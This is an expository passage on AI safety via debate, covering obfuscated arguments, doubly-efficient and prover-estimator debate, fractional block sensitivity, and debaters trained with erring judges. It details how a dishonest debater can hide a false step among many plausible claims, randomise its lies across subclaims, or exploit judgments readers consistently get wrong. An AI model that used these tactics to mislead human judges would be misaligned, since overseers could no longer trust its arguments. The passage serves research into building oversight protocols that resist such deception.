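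Suppose the judge has records of 100 other novels, with chapter scores from some readers and verdicts on the whole book from others. Alice's rule matches the verdicts on 70 of the novels and Bob's on 80. The rules give different results for 22 novels, and Bob's is right about 16 of those. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence for Bob's. The debaters can also argue about these totals by halving, since each is a count over 100 records. The judge would need the following:

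- reference books that neither debater chose, similar in kind to the one in dispute;
- rules that the debaters stated before seeing how the reference books turned out, because with enough attempts anyone can find a rule that fits 100 books by accident;
- verdicts from enough readers that a second panel would mostly agree with the first.

A rule for tangled architecture is easier to test than a rule for pacing because it can be checked against consequences that don't depend on taste. Developers who call a program tangled usually mean that changing it is slow and risky, and companies keep records of bugs and of how long changes take. Sturtevant's study tested individual files this way, and a similar study of many whole programs could show which measures best predict bugs and slow changes. For novels, the nearest equivalent might be the chapter at which readers give up, though people also abandon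 books for reasons other than pace.

Records can't settle a disagreement about what the artifact is for. One publisher may want a novel that nobody puts down before the end, and another a slow book for patient readers. They could accept the same chapter scores and the same evidence about readers and still need different rules for judging pacing. A judge who works for one of them can ask for its rule before the debate starts. A judge with no such instruction could give a conditional verdict, for example that the book drags for readers who expect a thriller but not for those who expect a family saga.

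## Whether a debater with limited computation can locate the false step

If debaters dispute a novel's total score for pace, the honest one can add up the chapter scores to find which half of the total is false. Other claims are harder to break down, and a debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step behind it is wrong.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem after staging debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often construct arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

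### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, says the number is prime. A computer can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know she is wrong. Alice argues that if the number had two factors, the smaller would lie in one of two ranges, and she claims that neither range contains it. Whichever range Bob picks, she divides it in two and makes the same claim about each part. To pick the right range every time, Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a practical amount of time.

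They don't expect this argument to fool a judge. Bob can explain that testing a number is easy and factoring it is hard, so his failure to name the right range is weak evidence that Alice is right. But their general method produces arguments that are harder to recognize.

Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge can carry 40-ton trucks. She picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, for example that the builders used the stronger of two grades of steel. She then claims both that they did and that, if they did, the bridge can carry the trucks. Exactly one of these claims is false. If the steel is the weaker grade, it is the first, and otherwise it is the second. Bob can't tell which without testing the steel.

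Alice can defend each of the two claims in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

An honest Bob would reply that each step is probably right but at least one is wrong. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 steps. The judge has trouble telling the two arguments apart by checking steps, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too. The judge could treat Bob's failure to name a false step as evidence for Alice, but only with some reason to think that Bob would have found one if there were one. Bob may know from long experience that arguments of this form tend to go wrong, but have no way to convey that to the judge.

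Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had 20 to 30 claims each before the debaters had finished expanding them, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some may have been easier to find than they seemed.

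They had hoped that debaters could guide a judge through an argument far too long to write out. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw in it. This holds when the argument is short or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps are false. In complexity theory, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in the class MA, which is like NP except that the judge may make random choices when checking a witness. Theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

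### Writing out every step

One remedy, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The debate then continues as in cross-examination, with the judge checking only the step that Bob calls false, but the honest debater's computation is limited. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is.

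Alice can no longer leave a claim about the steel unsupported. She has to continue her argument until the judge could check every step, so Bob can check the steps too, one after another. If she says that no two chapters of a 64-chapter novel conflict, she has to give a reason for each of the 2,016 pairs. Bob has a lot to read, but he will recognize the false reason when he reaches it.

This protocol works only if somebody can write down the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version that a person could judge is too long for the system to produce. Suppose an AI system can see at once whether two modules of a program interfere with each other, but would need 10,000 small steps to demonstrate it to a person. The argument for all 2,016 pairs of modules would then have about 20 million steps. Alice could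 expand only the part that Bob disputes, but then Bob has to know which part to dispute, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The protocol also has a version for steps on which people disagree. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, Alice might exclude a study and estimate that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with Alice's estimate.

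The number of ratings grows with the square of K, a bound on how much small shifts in individual judgments can change the conclusion. K is very large for a claim that all 2,016 pairs are free of conflict, because even a 0.01% chance of conflict in each pair can give the whole claim about an 18% chance of being false. The constants are also large, so even when K is 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem shows that the number of ratings needn't grow with the length of the argument, but the protocol is far from practical.

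### Letting Bob say that he doesn't know

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the error to estimating probabilities. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's errors if she gets their direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong.

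In the argument about the bridge, Bob can say that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each has a 25% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent with his belief that the bridge can't carry the trucks. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, she gains nothing on average whichever claim she picks, so an obfuscated argument no longer helps her.

An honest Alice can now have trouble defending a true claim. Suppose she says that no two chapters of the novel conflict, and she is right. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one of the 2,016 pairs conflicts, and that each pair is equally likely to be the one. This contradicts her conclusion, but his probability for any particular pair is off by only 1 in 2,016, so Alice can't point to a pair he is wrong about by more than that.

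To rule this out, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. In a code review, Alice could do this with many overlapping tests, so that doubts about one test have little effect on the conclusion.

If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from unstable arguments. Their first definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which three of them, Chen, Li and Xun, later found and fixed.

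The corrected theorem still has two important limits. It covers Alice's average success over many questions, not her success on each one. It also shows that Bob has a good reply to any fixed strategy of Alice's, but it gives no practical way to find that reply, because the construction in the proof requires knowing the right answers. The hope is that training will find a similar strategy for Bob.

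### Fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li and colleagues, again lets Bob pick a subclaim, but he picks at random and doesn't need to know which ones are false. The probabilities he should use depend on how many of Alice's answers would have to be wrong for her conclusion to be wrong.

Suppose Alice divides a claim into q subclaims, says whether each is true, and combines her answers by a rule that both sides accept. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they all changed and the rest stayed the same. If changing one false answer would reverse the conclusion, that answer is a sensitive block by itself.

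The *fractional block sensitivity* of her argument, ρ, is the solution to a linear program, which is a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible within limits that are also sums. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0. Then

ρ = the largest possible value of Σ w_B, where, for each subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a twin, called its dual. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0, and

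ρ = the smallest possible value of Σ t_i, where, for each sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims in it add up to at least 1.

The two values are always equal. If Alice's conclusion is false, then the set of all her false answers is a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The weights t_i of her false answers therefore sum to at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims sum to ρ. If Bob picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, he picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

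To hide her lies, a dishonest Alice can choose block B with probability w_B/ρ and lie about exactly the subclaims in it. Each subclaim is then false with probability at most 1/ρ, so a Bob who can't tell which answers are false has no better way of choosing.

The number ρ is also the smallest value for which the argument is ρ-stable, so the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate is in effect a limit on fractional block sensitivity.

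### Conflicts and brisk chapters

Suppose Alice claims that no two chapters of the 64-chapter novel conflict. Her argument joins 2,016 subclaims by AND, one for each pair of chapters. A single false subclaim reverses the conclusion, so each needs a weight of at least 1, and ρ is 2,016. If only one pair conflicts, Bob has a 1 in 2,016 chance of picking it.

Now suppose both sides agree that the book is sound if at least 32 of its chapters are brisk, and Alice says that 43 are. If the book is not sound, at most 31 chapters are brisk, so she has lied about at least 12 of the 43. Bob can give each of the 43 a weight of 1/12 and the others no weight. Any sensitive block contains at least 12 of the 43, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the chapters is 43/12, or about 3.6. If the book is not sound and Bob picks one of the 43 at random, his chance of finding a false answer is at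 least 12/43, or about 28%.

If Alice claims exactly 32 brisk chapters, one false answer is enough to reverse the conclusion, and ρ is 32. This table shows how quickly the number falls as her claimed margin grows:

| Alice's claim | Fewest false answers if the conclusion is false | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a false answer | Random checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two chapters conflict | 1 of 2,016 | 2,016 | 0.05% | 9,282 |
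| 32 chapters are brisk | 1 of 32 | 32 | 3.1% | 146 |
| 39 chapters are brisk | 8 of 39 | 4.9 | 21% | 21 |
| 43 chapters are brisk | 12 of 43 | 3.6 | 28% | 15 |
| All 64 chapters are brisk | 33 of 64 | 1.9 | 52% | 7 |

The last column assumes that Bob picks a subclaim at random each time and may pick the same one twice. For the first two claims, checking every subclaim once would take less work, so random checking has no advantage.

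The opposite claim, that the book is inconsistent, can have a ρ of 1. Say Alice claims that chapters 3 and 41 conflict and that no other pair does. Her conclusion that the book is inconsistent would be reversed only if those two chapters turned out to be compatible, so Bob knows exactly what to check. A claim with a short witness can therefore have the lowest possible sensitivity, even though its denial has a very high one.

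### The 2026 protocol

Before the debate begins, the two sides agree on the rule for combining answers, the number of levels d, and the largest sensitivity they will allow, which ρ stands for from here on. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She divides her claim into subclaims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into her original one, she loses.
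3. Bob solves the dual linear program. If the sensitivity of Alice's answers is greater than ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. Alice has to defend her answer to it by going back to step 2.
5. After d levels, a person judges the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the person's.

If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^−d, whatever she does. This is because whenever the claim in dispute is false, either Alice breaks a rule and loses, or Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another false claim. After d levels, the probability that Alice has already lost or the claim in dispute is still false is therefore at least ρ^−d.

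For example, suppose each chapter has nine scenes and is brisk if at least five of them are. Alice says that 43 chapters are brisk, Bob picks one of them, and she says that seven of its scenes are brisk. If the chapter isn't brisk, at least three of those seven answers are false. Bob has at least a 12/43 × 3/7 chance, or about 12%, of reaching a false answer about a scene. Over 37 such debates, he has a 99% chance of catching her at least once, and the judge reads at most 37 of the book's 576 scenes.

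More levels make a false claim much harder to catch. With ten levels and a sensitivity of 43/12 at each, the guarantee is only about 1 in 350,000. Even so, if each claim had 64 subclaims, checking every branch of the argument would take vastly longer.

Honesty is each side's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other side does, and this holds for each question separately. Prover-estimator debate lacks both properties, although it handles the same class of problems. Bob's task is also easier than in a halving debate, because he has to understand how Alice's subclaims support her conclusion but doesn't have to judge whether they are true.

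The sensitivity limit forces a dishonest Alice to tell many lies. With a limit of 5, she has to claim at least 39 brisk chapters, so if the book has too few, at least 8 of her answers are false. But the limit also prevents an honest Alice from defending a book with exactly 35 brisk chapters, even though the agreed rule counts it as sound. Li and colleagues consider the limit natural for claims that rest on human judgment, since one should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgments and fails if any of them is wrong. This seems reasonable for pace, where a margin of three chapters could depend on a reader's mood. It is less satisfying for conflicts, because a consistent novel needs every pair of chapters to be compatible.

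### Why no protocol of this kind does much better

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol uses close to the minimum resources possible if the debaters can consult human judgment only as a black box.

The proof treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see how the whole argument fits together and can ask for m judgments. Suppose every division in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then changing some of the answers at the bottom can reverse the conclusion while changing the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A checker who is right 99% of the time both before and after the change therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgments.

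If a checker examines only 20 of the 2,016 pairs, at least one pair has no more than a 20/2,016 chance, or about 1%, of being examined. If that pair is the one that conflicts, the checker will almost always miss it. To be right 99% of the time, the checker has to examine at least 1,976 pairs. With 43 claimed brisk chapters, the same formula gives a minimum of four.

This lower bound doesn't contradict the result that doubly-efficient debate needs only a constant number of human judgments, because it counts Bob's judgments together with the person's. If Bob has learned to predict what people would say about each pair, he can examine all 2,016 himself and show a person only the one that matters.

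The bound also assumes that one answer reveals nothing about another, which is rarely true of a novel. Someone who reads chapters 3 and 41 to check whether they conflict also learns something about the 124 other pairs that include either chapter.

Li and colleagues see two ways around the bound. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or it might look inside human judgment instead of only asking for answers. Looking inside a black box leads to much stronger results in other parts of complexity theory, but with human judgment it would require something like reading the code that produces a person's opinions, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

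### Flaws that are easy to show but hard to find

A contradiction looks easier to show than slow pacing when measured by certificate complexity, the number of parts needed for a proof, but sensitivity can reverse the order. A contradiction between chapters 3 and 41 of a 64-chapter book takes only those two chapters to prove, but a critic who picks one pair at random has a 1 in 2,016 chance of finding it. If only 31 of the chapters are brisk, proving that fewer than half are brisk takes 33 slow chapters. But if Alice has to name 43 chapters as brisk, at least 12 of them must be slow, and Bob needs only about 15 random checks among those she named to be almost sure of finding one.

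To win the debate, Bob only has to find a false entry in Alice's account. He doesn't have to prove that the book falls short, which would require ruling out every way the unread chapters could save it. A diffuse flaw can force Alice to put false entries throughout her account, but she needs only one to hide a single contradiction.

The reversal disappears if Bob can search for the conflict. An AI system that can read the whole novel might list every character who dies and then look for them in later chapters, instead of picking pairs at random. A computer could even compare all 2,016 pairs easily. Once Bob has found the pair, the high sensitivity of Alice's claim no longer matters. Factoring RSA-2048 is different because the possible factors run up to about 10³⁰⁸, far too many to try.

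A direct search can still fail because Bob doesn't recognize the error. The automated checker for ConStory-Bench missed 45% of planted errors even though it had the full text of each story. A better critic could miss fewer, whereas the odds of blind guessing are the same for every critic.

The advantage of diffuse flaws can disappear too. If a book has 31 brisk chapters and the rules let Alice claim 32, she needs only one false entry, and Bob has a 1 in 32 chance of picking it. Sampling also works badly if Alice exaggerates so slightly in each chapter that the judge can't detect it in any one of them.

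A judge might therefore use different methods for different claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the optimistic possibility that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for the precise parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For a codebase, a program could check the units at every interface, since one mismatch can cause a disaster, while debate could address whether the design as a whole is too tangled. Some important claims may suit neither method. Whether a novel's plot makes sense, for example, may depend on many uncertain judgments, any one of which could be decisive.

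### Debaters who must learn what the judge accepts

The sensitivity protocol assumes that an honest Alice knows the right answers and what the judge will say about them. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to learn this as they go. Questions arrive one at a time. Alice proposes an answer, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never learn whether it was right. Alice's answer counts as a mistake if it is wrong, even if the judge sides with her.

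The usual way to train Bob is to penalize him whenever Alice wins. Lechner and colleagues point out that if Alice has the right answer and a perfect argument, she could win every time. So all of Bob's strategies do equally badly in the worst case, including agreeing with everything Alice says.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate the same question repeatedly, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. The judge always gives the right answer if Alice uses the good argument, and gives whatever answer Bob supports if she uses the bad one. Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with both the wrong answer and the bad argument. If she does, and Bob always agrees with her, she wins every round and has no reason to change. Over 1,000 rounds, the two therefore make at least 250 mistakes on average.

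The proposed remedy is to penalize Bob only for losing debates he could have won. He then learns to contradict Alice, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, no matter how many rounds there are.

Even this is not always enough. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opponents trained in this way can get half of the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong. They suggest that training with cooperating systems deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and developers set debaters against each other because they can't assume that debaters have that goal.

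### Judges who err

A judge's errors can disproportionately harm learning. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts, if the judge behaves as the debaters expect. If the judge also gives k unexpected wrong verdicts on average, the debaters can be made to give at least 1.5k wrong answers, whatever strategy they follow.

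The general result covers only debaters who don't make random choices. It uses a number d, the *debate learning dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can't avoid even when the judge never errs. For every d, there are cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, the learner is told the answer after each question, and if k of those answers are wrong, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. The k × d result describes worst cases, so a typical judge's errors may do much less harm.

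Errors also matter when a judge uses repeated debates to decide about one book. Suppose each debate has a fresh reader who misjudges the final subclaim 5% of the time, at random. An honest Alice who claims 43 brisk chapters now loses 5% of her debates. If the book isn't sound, a dishonest Alice who makes the same claim loses at least 30%. A judge who holds 50 debates and rejects the claim if Alice loses eight or more will be wrong less than 1% of the time, whether Alice is honest or dishonest.

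The same readers are almost useless for checking the claim that no two chapters conflict. An honest Alice loses 5% of the debates, and an Alice who is hiding one conflict loses about 5.04%. Telling these rates apart with the same confidence would take around five million debates. Even a wide margin may not help if the readers' errors aren't random. Suppose 12 slow chapters seem brisk to every reader. An Alice who needs 12 false entries can use those chapters for them, and no number of debates will expose her.
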